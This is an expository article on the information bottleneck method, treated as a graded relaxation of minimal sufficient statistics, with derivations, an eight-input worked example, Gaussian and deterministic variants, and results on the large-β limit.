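# The information bottleneck as a graded form of minimal sufficiency

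## What is a minimal sufficient statistic, and why relax it?

The information bottleneck is a method for summarising one random variable, the input X, so that the summary stays useful for predicting another, the target Y. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in 1999. X might be the text of an email and Y whether the email is spam, or X might be a hundred noisy measurements and Y the physical constant behind them. The method aims for a summary T that keeps little of the detail in X but much of the information relevant to Y. Keeping more information about Y usually means keeping more detail from X, so the result is a curve that shows the most information about Y any summary can retain for each amount of detail kept.

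The curve generalises the minimal sufficient statistic. In the early 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher defined a sufficient statistic, a summary of data that loses nothing relevant to the quantity under study. The minimal sufficient statistic is the smallest such summary. It is a single exact answer, whereas the bottleneck offers a range of approximate ones. Some researchers claim that deep neural networks move towards the curve as they train. The curve might also make precise the idea that an abstraction can be approximately right. Work on natural latents (variables that make several observables independent of one another and can be recovered from any one of those observables) uses error thresholds for the same purpose. Both uses of the curve depend on the exact notion of minimal sufficiency, which is simple enough to work out in full.

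### Measuring information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X with finitely many values, it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) bits, which is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out the value of X. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is symmetric, so knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X by the same amount, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

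The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same values: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]. It is the average number of extra bits per symbol needed to encode data from p with a code designed for q instead of one designed for p. It is zero only when p and q are the same. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution p(x,y) and the product p(x)p(y), so it is the average number of extra bits needed per pair when the code treats X and Y as independent.

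Two variables, X and Y, are conditionally independent given a third, V, if X provides no further information about Y once V is known, so that I(X;Y|V) = 0. In *Trimming the Independent Fat*, James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2022) describe V as shielding X and Y from each other. Independent variables are not always conditionally independent. In lecture notes for a Duke University course, Xie gives the example of two independent coin tosses, each scored 0 or 1. Neither toss carries information about the other, but once their sum is known, each carries half a bit about the other on average.

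The last tool is the data processing inequality. If T depends on X alone (perhaps with some added randomness that has nothing to do with Y), then I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Processing cannot create information about Y that X did not have. To see why, consider the information that X and T together carry about Y, and count it in two orders. Starting with X gives I(X;Y) and nothing more, because T adds nothing once X is in hand. Starting with T gives I(T;Y) plus whatever X still adds. The totals must agree:

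I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).

The last term cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. It is the amount of information about Y that the summary loses, and it equals the average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)), the divergence between the prediction of Y from x and the prediction from the summary t.

### Sufficiency and minimality

A summary T is sufficient for Y when this loss is zero, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Equivalently, X and Y are conditionally independent given T. In Fisher's version, which has an unknown parameter in place of Y, a statistic is sufficient if the distribution of the sample given the statistic does not depend on the parameter. For example, someone estimating a coin's bias from a hundred tosses needs only the number of heads, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias.

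Sufficiency alone doesn't require discarding anything, because X is sufficient for itself. A sufficient statistic, meaning a deterministic function of X that is sufficient for Y, is minimal if it is also a function of every other sufficient statistic. It can therefore be computed from any of them without going back to the data. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, point out that any irreversible processing of a minimal sufficient statistic loses some information about Y.

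We can show that a minimal sufficient statistic exists by constructing one using only the conditional distribution of Y given X. Let φ map each input x to the whole distribution p(y|x). Two inputs get the same value of φ exactly when they support the same predictions about Y.

The map φ is sufficient because someone who knows φ(x) already knows the distribution of Y given x. Learning x as well doesn't change their prediction of Y, so I(X;Y|φ(X)) = 0.

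The statistic φ is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic S = s(X). Any such S has zero loss. Since the loss is an average of nonnegative divergences, the divergence must be zero for every x with positive probability, which means p(y|x) = p(y|s(x)) for those x. The value of s(x) therefore determines the distribution p(y|x), which is φ(x), so φ is a function of s.

Since applying a function never raises entropy, φ(X) also has the least entropy of all sufficient statistics. James and colleagues note that it is unique up to a relabelling of its values. However, it depends on the choice of target, and the same inputs may fall into different groups if Y is replaced with another variable.

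### An example with eight inputs

For example, let X take eight equally likely values, x₁ to x₈, and let Y be either 0 or 1. The values of X form four pairs, and both values in a pair give the same probability that Y = 1.

| Inputs | Probability of the pair | p(Y=1\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1/4 | 0.9 |
| x₃, x₄ | 1/4 | 0.8 |
| x₅, x₆ | 1/4 | 0.2 |
| x₇, x₈ | 1/4 | 0.1 |

X has eight equally likely values, so H(X) = 3 bits. The map φ sends both members of each pair to the same distribution, so the minimal sufficient statistic has four values, each with probability 1/4, and its entropy is 2 bits. The discarded bit records which member of the pair occurred, which gives no further information about Y.

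Over all inputs, Y = 1 with probability 1/2, so H(Y) = 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits given an input from the outer pairs (0.9 or 0.1) and 0.722 bits given one from the inner pairs (0.8 or 0.2). The average is 0.595 bits, so I(X;Y) ≈ 0.405 bits. A lossless summary here needs 2 bits to carry about 0.4 bits of information about Y, because Y is noisy and an exact summary has to record how confident a prediction should be as well as which way it should go.

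A predicted label is sufficient only when all the inputs that share it also share the full distribution of the target (Armstrong, 2026, *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*). In this example, the best guess is Y = 1 for x₁ to x₄ and Y = 0 for the rest, so one bit can record it. That bit is not sufficient, because it groups inputs whose predicted label has probability 0.9 with inputs whose predicted label has probability 0.8. It keeps 0.390 bits about Y, about 0.014 bits less than a sufficient statistic would keep.

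### Do they exist only for exponential families?

Writers on the information bottleneck often motivate it by saying that exact minimal sufficient statistics rarely exist. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) write that these statistics "only exist for very special distributions", meaning exponential families. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeats this almost word for word, and *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) limits the claim to "non-trivial" minimal sufficient statistics.

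Taken literally, this is false. The construction above never mentions exponential families. Given the joint distribution of X and Y, one can form p(y|x), and p(y|x) is minimal sufficient. Nor does the argument need finitely many values: Armstrong states the result for standard Borel spaces, a class broad enough to cover nearly any variable met in practice. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby even rely on such a statistic in their own experiment, where 4,096 input patterns fall into 64 groups that form a minimal sufficient partition for the kind of rule they test. (In the classical setting, with a family of distributions and no probabilities over the parameter, statisticians have constructed pathological families that lack a minimal sufficient statistic. These are curiosities, and exponential families are not the dividing line there either.)

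What is rare is a sufficient statistic that stays small as the data grow. Let the input be a sample of n independent draws from a distribution p(x|θ) with an unknown parameter θ. An exponential family is a set of distributions of the form

p(x|θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ)·g(x) − A(θ)),

where g(x) is a fixed list of numbers computed from a single draw, η(θ) is a list of weights of the same length, and A(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Multiply n of these together and the parameter interacts with the data only through the sum of g(x) over the draws. That sum is therefore sufficient, and it is as short for ten million draws as for ten. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance it consists of two numbers, the sum of the draws and the sum of their squares.

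The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem states the converse, that under certain regularity conditions only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed as the sample size n grows. *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) credits the idea to Fisher in 1934. Georges Darmois published a version in French in 1935, and Edwin Pitman and Koopman followed in 1936, Koopman with *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*.

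One of the theorem's regularity conditions is that the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) uses the uniform distribution to show what happens without it. For draws from the interval between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest draw alone is sufficient at any sample size, but the uniform distributions do not form an exponential family. The theorem also requires some smoothness, because otherwise a statistic could encode a hundred numbers as one by interleaving their digits.

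A minimal sufficient statistic can exist without having a fixed size. One example is the Cauchy distribution with an unknown centre, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails that does not belong to an exponential family. The minimal sufficient statistic for its centre is the list of draws in sorted order. This discards only the order in which the draws arrived, so for n draws it contains n numbers.

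*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) and the review *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) both correctly state the point as a restriction on dimension and sample size. The mistaken version presumably arose when someone dropped the words about fixed dimension and others copied the error.

Even the correct version is a weak reason to use the bottleneck in classification, the setting for much of the later argument. If Y is a label with k possible values, p(y|x) is a list of k probabilities that sum to one, so k − 1 numbers describe it completely, whether x is one pixel or a million. The problem of growing dimension arises for continuous parameters, so relaxing minimal sufficiency in classification needs a different justification.

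### Why exactness is too strict

The better reason to relax minimal sufficiency is that it treats every difference between conditional distributions as equally important. Armstrong notes that merging inputs loses no information about the target if and only if they share the same conditional distribution of the target. Inputs whose distributions are nearly equal must therefore be kept separate, just like inputs whose distributions are very different.

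If we add 0.001 to p(Y=1|x) for one member of each pair in the eight-input example, so that x₁ stays at 0.9 and x₂ moves to 0.901, all eight distributions differ. The minimal sufficient statistic then grows from four values to eight and from 2 bits to 3, so it no longer compresses X. Any such change, however small, would have the same effect. Yet keeping the original four groups would lose less than two millionths of a bit of information about Y.

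This is normal with real data, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Suppose a researcher observes each of the eight original inputs a thousand times and estimates p(Y=1|x) from the counts. The true probabilities for x₁ and x₂ are both 0.9, but the chance that their counts agree is only about 3%. Roughly nine times in ten, no two inputs have the same estimate, so the minimal sufficient statistic of the estimated distribution keeps all eight apart. A test for exact equality will therefore nearly always miss inputs whose true probabilities are equal.

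Even real differences can add little information about Y for the memory they use. The distinction between 0.9 and 0.8, together with the matching one between 0.2 and 0.1, takes up a full bit of the minimal sufficient statistic but contributes only 0.014 of its 0.405 bits about Y. Someone with little memory would probably drop that bit first, though someone with plenty may want to keep it. Minimal sufficiency doesn't allow this choice, because it requires keeping all the information about Y.

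This complaint also applies to exponential families, even though their exact sufficient statistics are short. *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2016) finds that storing an exact sufficient statistic takes more memory than storing one that is only approximately sufficient, so there is still a reason to want an approximate one.

One way to loosen the definition is to keep sufficiency exact and weaken minimality. Cvitkovic and Koliander require a summary to be minimal only among the functions that a given class of models, such as deep networks, can compute. This avoids requiring a summary that is impractical to compute, but it still forbids merging 0.9 with 0.901.

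The information bottleneck relaxes sufficiency by letting T depend on X partly at random and keep less than all of I(X;Y). It replaces the strict requirement with a trade-off, minimising I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), where each bit of information about Y offsets β bits about X.

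## How does the information bottleneck trade detail for prediction?

The bottleneck's objective comes from rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. A lossy compressor saves space by giving up exact recovery of the original, so it needs a measure of how bad each error is. The bottleneck derives that measure from the target Y.

### Compression with a chosen error measure

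The rate of a summary, I(X;T), is the number of bits it keeps about the input. It is also the number of bits stored per input, in the long run, when an encoder compresses many independent inputs together. A distortion measure d(x,t) scores how poorly the summary t represents the input x. The rate–distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate at which the average distortion is no more than D.

Suppose a source emits independent binary symbols, 30% of them ones, and distortion is the fraction of symbols reproduced wrongly. Exact storage takes 0.881 bits per symbol. If 8.1% of the symbols may be wrong, the minimum falls to 0.475 bits per symbol, which is a limit for very long blocks. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) gives a code for blocks of three symbols that keeps only 000, 001, 010 and 100 and replaces any other block with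 the nearest of these. This code also gets 8.1% of the symbols wrong, but it uses 0.667 bits per symbol.

To find the best encoder, meaning the conditional distribution p(t|x), one minimises I(X;T) + β × (average distortion), where β is the price of distortion. The solution has the form

p(t|x) = p(t) 2^(−β d(x,t)) / Z(x,β),

where Z makes the probabilities for each x sum to one. An input is likely to go to a summary that represents it cheaply, and a larger β makes this preference sharper. (Most papers have e in place of 2 because they use natural logarithms.) Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published an algorithm for this problem in 1972, and it is still the standard one.

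Rate–distortion theory takes the distortion measure d as given, but often nobody knows what d should be. Choosing d amounts to choosing which features of the input matter, and the theory provides no method for doing so. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) uses speech as an example. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so a listener who wants only the words could do without most of the information in the recording. But d must assign a number to every pair of original and compressed sounds, and it is hard to say which numbers would preserve the words and little else. Squared error between the two waves would be a poor choice, since a short delay leaves every word intact but can produce a large error.

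### Letting the target define the distortion

Tishby and colleagues replace the distortion measure with a second variable. If the transcript is Y, the relevant part of the recording is whatever helps to predict the words. If Y is the speaker's identity, the same recording calls for a different summary. The method needs the joint distribution p(x,y), and it requires T to depend on X alone, so that T can learn about Y only through X. It then looks for the encoder that minimises

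I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The second term is the relevance, the information the summary keeps about the target. One can equally fix a minimum relevance and minimise the rate. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that Witsenhausen and Wyner studied nearly the same problem in 1975 to prove a result about the information two variables have in common.

No distortion measure appears in the objective, but there is one hidden in it. The relevance equals I(X;Y) minus the information the summary loses, and that loss is the average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)), as the proof of the data processing inequality showed. Substituting this gives

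I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) = I(X;T) + β × (average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) − β I(X;Y).

The last term doesn't depend on the encoder, so it doesn't affect which encoder is best. The remaining terms form a rate–distortion problem with distortion d(x,t) = D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)). Assigning x to t adds little distortion when they give similar predictions about Y, even if the inputs assigned to t differ in other ways. However, p(y|t) depends on which inputs the encoder assigns to t, so the distortion changes with the encoder.

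Tishby and colleagues stress that they derive the Kullback–Leibler divergence from their principle rather than assume it. This is true, but their choice of mutual information already determines the divergence. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy show that the bottleneck is equivalent to a compression problem in which predictions of Y are probability distributions, scored by the logarithmic loss, log₂ of one over the probability given to the true value. Predicting from t instead of x raises the average loss by exactly D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)). So the user still makes two choices, the target and the logarithmic loss. These are usually much easier to make than choosing a penalty for every pair of sounds, though a user who cares only about the most likely label may prefer a different loss.

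### The three equations

The optimal encoder must satisfy three equations at once. Tishby and colleagues derive them with the calculus of variations, but the fact that a divergence is never negative is enough. Let q(t) and q(y|t) be guesses at the distribution of the summary and at the predictions it supports, and define

F = Σ p(x) p(t|x) { log₂[p(t|x)/q(t)] + β D(p(y|x)‖q(y|t)) },

summed over x and t. When both guesses are correct, F is the rate plus β times the information lost. Now minimise F over one distribution at a time, holding the other two fixed.

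A wrong guess q(t) adds D(p(t)‖q(t)) to F, so the best choice is the true distribution of the summary:

p(t) = Σₓ p(t|x) p(x).

A wrong guess q(y|t) adds β times the average of D(p(y|t)‖q(y|t)). The best choice is again the true one, which averages the predictions of the inputs assigned to t:

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t).

For the encoder, the contribution of each x to F is p(x) times a divergence between p(t|x) and a fixed target distribution, plus a constant. That divergence is zero when the encoder matches the target distribution:

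p(t|x) = p(t) 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x,β).

This is the rate–distortion solution with the divergence in place of d. The equations are called self-consistent because each one contains distributions that the others determine. They describe the solution but don't give a direct way to calculate it.

### The algorithm

They do suggest a procedure, which generalises the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Choose β, a number of classes (possible values of T) and a starting encoder p(t|x).
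2. Compute p(t) and p(y|t) from the encoder, using the first two equations.
3. Compute a new encoder from p(t) and p(y|t), using the third.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective barely changes.

Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020) state in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* that the number of classes never needs to be more than the number of inputs plus one.

In the eight-input example, p(Y=1|x) is 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for the four pairs. Let T have two classes, a and b, and let β = 4. Suppose the starting encoder assigns x₁ to x₄ to class a with probability 0.6, and x₅ to x₈ with probability 0.4. Each class then has probability 1/2, and p(Y=1|a) is 0.57, slightly above one half. Because x₁ and x₂ fit class a better than class b, step 3 raises their probability of being assigned to a to 0.71. For x₃ and x₄ it rises to 0.66. Class a now contains more of the inputs that favour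 Y = 1, so p(Y=1|a) rises to 0.63, and the next update raises the two assignment probabilities to 0.85 and 0.79. After a few more rounds they converge to 0.995 and 0.983, with p(Y=1|a) = 0.843. The rate is then 0.915 bits and the relevance 0.373 bits.

Every step lowers F or leaves it unchanged, and F cannot go below zero, so its value converges, though not necessarily to the global minimum. F is convex in each of the three distributions separately but not in all three together, so changing any one distribution may fail to lower F even when changing several at once would. Zaidi and colleagues contrast this with the ordinary Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which always reaches the optimum because its distortion measure stays fixed. The problem persists in later extensions. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (2026), for example, proves that its own algorithm never raises the objective,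 but cannot guarantee that it reaches the global optimum.

A run can get stuck because of its starting encoder. If the encoder sends every input to class a with probability 0.5, both classes support the same prediction, so step 3 leaves the encoder unchanged. In the example, the small lean at the start was enough to avoid this. A run can also get stuck if a class starts empty, because the third equation multiplies by p(t), which keeps a class with probability zero at zero. If T has four classes but the starting encoder uses only two, no run on the eight inputs can keep more than 0.390 bits about Y, however large β is.

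It is less clear how much the starting point matters in practice. Experiments in *The deterministic information bottleneck* (Strouse and Schwab, 2016) suggest that it can affect the answer, although Strouse and Schwab write that the objective seems smooth enough to prevent this. When they started with most of the probability on a single class, the algorithm skipped a range of low-relevance solutions and, at the high-relevance end, failed to extract all of I(X;Y). The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the best result, as *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm* (2026) does for a variant of the method.

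Small problems can also be solved without this difficulty. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that the bottleneck becomes a convex problem if the summary ranges over all possible predictions about Y, because the distortion between an input and a given prediction is then fixed. When Y is binary, a prediction is one number between 0 and 1, so a fine grid covers the possibilities. This method confirms that the two-class solution above is the global optimum for β = 4. The grid becomes far too large when Y has many possible values.

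### The curve

Each value of β gives one compromise between rate and relevance. The bottleneck curve collects the best of them. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, define it as

F(r) = the maximum of I(T;Y) over all summaries with I(X;T) ≤ r.

(This F is a function of the rate and is different from the quantity that the algorithm minimises.) The curve plots relevance on the vertical axis against rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the origin and never falls, and no summary lies above it. Relevance cannot exceed I(X;Y). It also cannot exceed the rate, because T gets all its information about Y from X.

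The curve is concave, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never goes above it. Suppose we choose between two summaries on the curve by tossing a biased coin, independent of X and Y, and record the result as part of the new summary. The new summary's rate and relevance are then weighted averages of those of the original two. Varying the coin's bias therefore achieves every point on the line between them, and the best summary at each rate must do at least as well. Because the curve is concave, each extra bit of rate adds no more relevance than the one before.

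All summaries with the same objective value c lie on the line relevance = (rate − c)/β, which has slope 1/β. Lowering c moves the line upwards. At the minimum, the line just touches the curve, so the curve's slope there is also 1/β. A large β leads to the flat part on the right, where a little more relevance takes many bits of rate. When β is 1 or less, the line is at least as steep as the ceiling "relevance = rate", and an empty summary is optimal. The ceiling also limits the curve's slope at the origin to 1, so Tishby and colleagues cannot be right to describe it as infinite there. Papers differ in which term β multiplies. Kolchinsky and colleagues maximise I(T;Y) − β I(X;T), so their β is one over the β used here.

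Some points for the eight inputs are easy to compute by hand using hard summaries, which assign each input to one class without randomness. The rate of a hard summary is its entropy.

| Summary of the eight inputs | Rate (bits) | Relevance (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One class for everything | 0 | 0 |
| Two classes, random encoder (β = 4) | 0.915 | 0.373 |
| Two classes, hard: x₁–x₄ and x₅–x₈ | 1 | 0.390 |
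| Four classes, hard: one for each pair | 2 | 0.405 |
| Eight classes, hard: one for each input | 3 | 0.405 |

Replacing the minimal sufficient statistic (four classes) with the predicted label (two hard classes) halves the rate and loses about 0.014 bits of relevance.

The true curve lies on or above all these points, since a random encoder may do better than a hard one at the same rate. The tangent at the β = 4 solution has slope 1/4, and a concave curve never rises above its tangents, so no summary with a rate of 1 bit keeps more than 0.394 bits about Y. The hard two-class summary is within 0.004 bits of that bound, so a random encoder cannot do much better at 1 bit.

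### Gaussian variables

For most distributions, the curve has to be computed with the algorithm, but there are a few exceptions. Zaidi and colleagues give one in which X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of X that is wrong with some fixed probability. The best summary is then another noisy copy of X, with more noise at lower rates. *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) solves the most useful exception, in which X and Y are jointly normal.

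If X and Y are single numbers with correlation ρ, the best summary is X plus independent normal noise. At rate R its relevance is

I(T;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ² + ρ² 2^(−2R)).

For ρ² = 0.8, X carries 1.161 bits of information about Y. A summary with a rate of 1 bit keeps 0.661 bits of that information, one with a rate of 2 bits keeps 1.000, and one with a rate of 3 bits keeps 1.117. No finite rate keeps all 1.161 bits, because even the minimal sufficient statistic here must record X to unlimited precision and so has infinite entropy. The bottleneck still provides good summaries at finite rates.

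When X and Y are vectors, the summary is T = AX + ξ, where ξ is standard normal noise and the matrix A picks out the useful directions in X. These directions are the left eigenvectors vᵢ of Σₓ|ᵧΣₓ⁻¹, where Σₓ is the covariance of X and Σₓ|ᵧ is its covariance once Y is known. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the fraction of the variance along vᵢ that remains after learning Y, so a small λᵢ marks a direction that is closely tied to the target. Direction i enters the summary only when β exceeds 1/(1 − λᵢ), and its row in A is then αᵢvᵢ, with

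αᵢ = √[(β(1 − λᵢ) − 1) / (λᵢrᵢ)],

where rᵢ is the variance of X along vᵢ. The weight αᵢ is zero at the threshold and grows from there. Chechik and colleagues plot an example with eigenvalues of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, for which the four directions enter at β ≈ 1.1, 2, 3.3 and 10. The number of dimensions jumps at these values, while the curve itself stays smooth.

Summing over the directions in use, the two coordinates of the curve are

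I(X;T) = ½ Σ log₂[(β − 1)(1 − λᵢ)/λᵢ] and I(T;Y) = I(X;T) − ½ Σ log₂[β(1 − λᵢ)].

Statisticians have used the same directions since the 1930s in canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of variables. They usually choose how many directions to keep with a significance test, whereas in the bottleneck β determines both the number of directions and their weights.

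### Hard summaries

The rate I(X;T) measures how much T reveals about X, which can be much less than the space needed to store T. Since I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), an encoder can reduce its rate by adding randomness. Strouse and Schwab found an extreme case in experiments with 256 inputs and 256 classes, where the original algorithm spread every input evenly over all the classes at small β. The resulting summary had a rate of zero, although storing its value would take 8 bits.

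They therefore proposed the deterministic information bottleneck, which minimises

H(T) − β I(T;Y).

To solve it, they start from the more general objective H(T) − α H(T|X) − β I(T;Y), which is the original bottleneck at α = 1, and let α shrink to zero. The random encoder then hardens into a rule that sends each x to the class t with the largest value of

log₂ p(t) − β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)).

The divergence favours a class with similar predictions, and the first term favours a class that is already large, so small classes tend to disappear. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. Strouse and Schwab leave open whether the limit of the solutions solves the limiting problem. Some hard encoder does solve it, because the new objective is a concave function of the encoder, and such a function reaches its minimum on this set at a corner, where every probability is 0 or 1.

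On randomly generated distributions, the two algorithms scored about equally well on the original objective, but the deterministic one did far better on its own objective and ran two to five times faster. It is probably the better choice for someone who wants to store a summary or read it as a list of groups. For the eight inputs, the two-class summary scores best on the deterministic objective when β is between about 2.6 and 70. Above 70, a gain of 0.014 bits of relevance outweighs another bit of storage.

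### Neural networks

The algorithm needs the full table p(x,y) and a sum over all inputs, which is impractical when X is an image. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces the exact quantities with bounds that a neural network can optimise from samples. One network, the encoder, maps x to the mean and covariance of a normal distribution and draws t from it. Another, the decoder, turns t into a prediction q(y|t). A fixed distribution r(t), usually a standard normal, replaces the unknown p(t). With these substitutes, the average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)) is at least the rate, and H(Y) plus the average of log₂ q(y|t) is at most the relevance. Training therefore minimises the average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)) − β log₂ q(y|t), which is an upper bound on the bottleneck objective apart from a constant. The first term penalises detail, and the second is β times the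 usual classification loss. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this method with β = 1,000 (in the convention used here) had an error rate of 1.13%, against 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came when the bound on the rate was between 10 and 100 bits, although identifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.3 bits. The bound may overstate the true rate, so we cannot tell from these figures how close the network came to the bottleneck curve.

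## When does the bottleneck return the minimal sufficient statistic?

Two of the summaries of the eight inputs lose nothing about Y, and the one with the lower rate, 2 bits instead of 3, is the minimal sufficient statistic. Because the bottleneck penalises rate, and a large β heavily penalises any loss of relevance, a large β should give this statistic or something close to it. At a finite β, the optimal summary usually falls slightly short of sufficiency, and published accounts of the large-β limit contradict one another.

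### The least-rate theorem

In *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) state a theorem for discrete variables: among all summaries with the greatest possible relevance, those with the lowest rate are exactly the minimal sufficient statistics.

A summary's relevance is at most I(X;Y), and the summaries that reach this maximum are the sufficient ones. Shamir and colleagues trace this result to Kullback and Leibler in 1951. The only step left in the proof is to compare the rates of these summaries.

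Write Z for φ(X), the minimal sufficient statistic that maps each input to its distribution p(y|x). (This Z has nothing to do with the normalising factor Z(x,β) in the encoder equation.) Let T be any summary with full relevance. The earlier argument that every sufficient statistic determines p(y|x) also covers random summaries, so Z is a function of T. We can then split what T reveals about X into what Z reveals and the rest:

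I(X;T) = H(Z) + I(X;T|Z).

No summary with full relevance can have a rate below H(Z), and Z has this rate. If T is a function of X, the last term, I(X;T|Z), equals H(T|Z), which is zero only when T is also a function of Z. Then T and Z are relabellings of each other, so T is minimal. Conversely, a minimal T is a function of Z by definition, so its rate is H(Z). For the eight inputs, H(Z) is 2 bits. A summary that separates x₁ from x₂ but keeps the other three pairs merged has a rate of 2.25 bits, and the extra 0.25 bits is I(X;T|Z).

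The theorem requires T to be a function of X. Shamir and colleagues define statistics that way, but part of their proof also allows random summaries, for which the theorem's "exactly" is too strong. Suppose T records the pair and the result of an unrelated coin toss. T keeps all the relevant information, and its rate is still 2 bits because the coin reveals nothing about X. But T is not a function of X, and storing it takes 3 bits. Cvitkovic and Koliander avoid the problem by restating the theorem for deterministic functions only. Replacing the rate with the entropy H(T), as the deterministic bottleneck does, would also remove it, since H(T) includes the coin's 1 bit.

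### Continuous inputs

Cvitkovic and Koliander show that half of the theorem fails when X is continuous. A minimal sufficient statistic still has the lowest rate, but a sufficient statistic with the lowest rate may not be minimal. In their example, X = (X₁, X₂) is a pair of independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ. The average of the draws is minimal sufficient for μ. The pair itself is sufficient but not minimal, because one can discard the difference between the draws without losing information about μ. The average has an infinite rate. If we divide its range into n equally likely intervals, the pair determines which interval the average falls in, so the rate is at least log₂ n bits, however large n is. Every other sufficient statistic in this example, including the pair, also has an infinite rate, so minimising the rate does not identify the minimal ones.

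The theorem fails when H(Z) is infinite, because every sufficient statistic then has infinite mutual information with X, and minimizing that information cannot single out Z. A continuous X does not always cause this. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, and the distribution of Y depends only on whether X exceeds one half, then Z has two values and an entropy of 1 bit, and the proof above works without change.

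Cvitkovic and Koliander's own remedy is to replace the rate with a quantity that stays finite. For a smooth enough function f, they define the conserved differential information as

C(X, f(X)) = H(f(X)) − average of log J_f(X).

H here is the entropy formula with an integral in place of the sum, and J_f measures how much f stretches volumes near each point. Multiplying f by two raises both terms equally, so rescaling leaves C unchanged, whereas irreversible processing lowers it. The result for irreversible processing holds only between functions with the same output space, so C cannot be used to compare the average of two draws with the pair itself. Within a fixed class of networks, though, minimising C among the functions with the greatest relevance gives a statistic that is minimal for that class. A 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,000 images with a relaxed version of this objective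 reached 81.6% accuracy, against 81.7% with the standard method, but training took roughly eight times as long.

They also conclude, too strongly, that minimising the bottleneck objective for continuous X has no formal connection to minimal sufficient statistics. Their example compares summaries of infinite rate, but the bottleneck at a finite β can choose summaries of finite rate, and those it chooses depend on X only through Z.

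### Two accounts of large β

Tishby and colleagues wrote in 1999 that as β goes to infinity, "we are pushed toward arbitrarily detailed quantization". In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) instead identified the limit with the grouping of inputs by p(y|x), which is the minimal sufficient statistic. Shamir and colleagues state in one part of their paper that T converges to a minimal sufficient statistic, and in another that the curve ends at a summary whose rate is H(X). For the eight inputs, the minimal sufficient statistic has a rate of 2 bits, while H(X) is 3 bits.

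The encoder equation in the 1999 paper already supports the first answer, because its right-hand side depends on the input x only through p(y|x). Two inputs with the same predictions, such as x₁ and x₂, therefore have the same class probabilities at every β. This holds for every solution of the equations, including the poor ones in which the algorithm can get stuck. No solution for the eight inputs has a rate above 2 bits.

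The two accounts agree when no two inputs lead to the same predictions, since Z is then a relabelling of X. They also broadly agree when Z is continuous, because T can then contain ever finer detail about Z. The 3-bit answer may also come from dropping the rate from the objective instead of letting β grow. If relevance is the only term, every sufficient summary is optimal, including X itself, but any penalty on the rate, however small, breaks this tie in favour of Z.

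### Averaging away useless detail

Armstrong turns this observation into an exact account of what useless detail costs, for any encoder and for continuous as well as discrete variables. The proof takes an arbitrary encoder p(t|x) and averages it over the inputs that share a value of Z:

q(t|z) = Σₓ p(t|x) p(x|z).

The new encoder computes z = φ(x) and draws t from q(t|z), so inputs with the same predictions get the same distribution over t. Armstrong shows that this leaves the relevance unchanged and lowers the rate by exactly I(X;T|Z).

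For the relevance, fix a value z. Given z, the input and the target are independent, because Z is sufficient, and T depends on the input alone. Hence

p(t,y|z) = Σₓ p(x|z) p(y|z) p(t|x) = p(y|z) q(t|z).

The averaged encoder produces the same joint distribution of T and Y given z, so I(T;Y) is the same, and so is I(Z;T). For the rate, Z is a function of X, so the original encoder has

I(X;T) = I(Z;T) + I(X;T|Z).

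Under the averaged encoder, T depends on X only through Z, so the last term is zero and the rate is I(Z;T).

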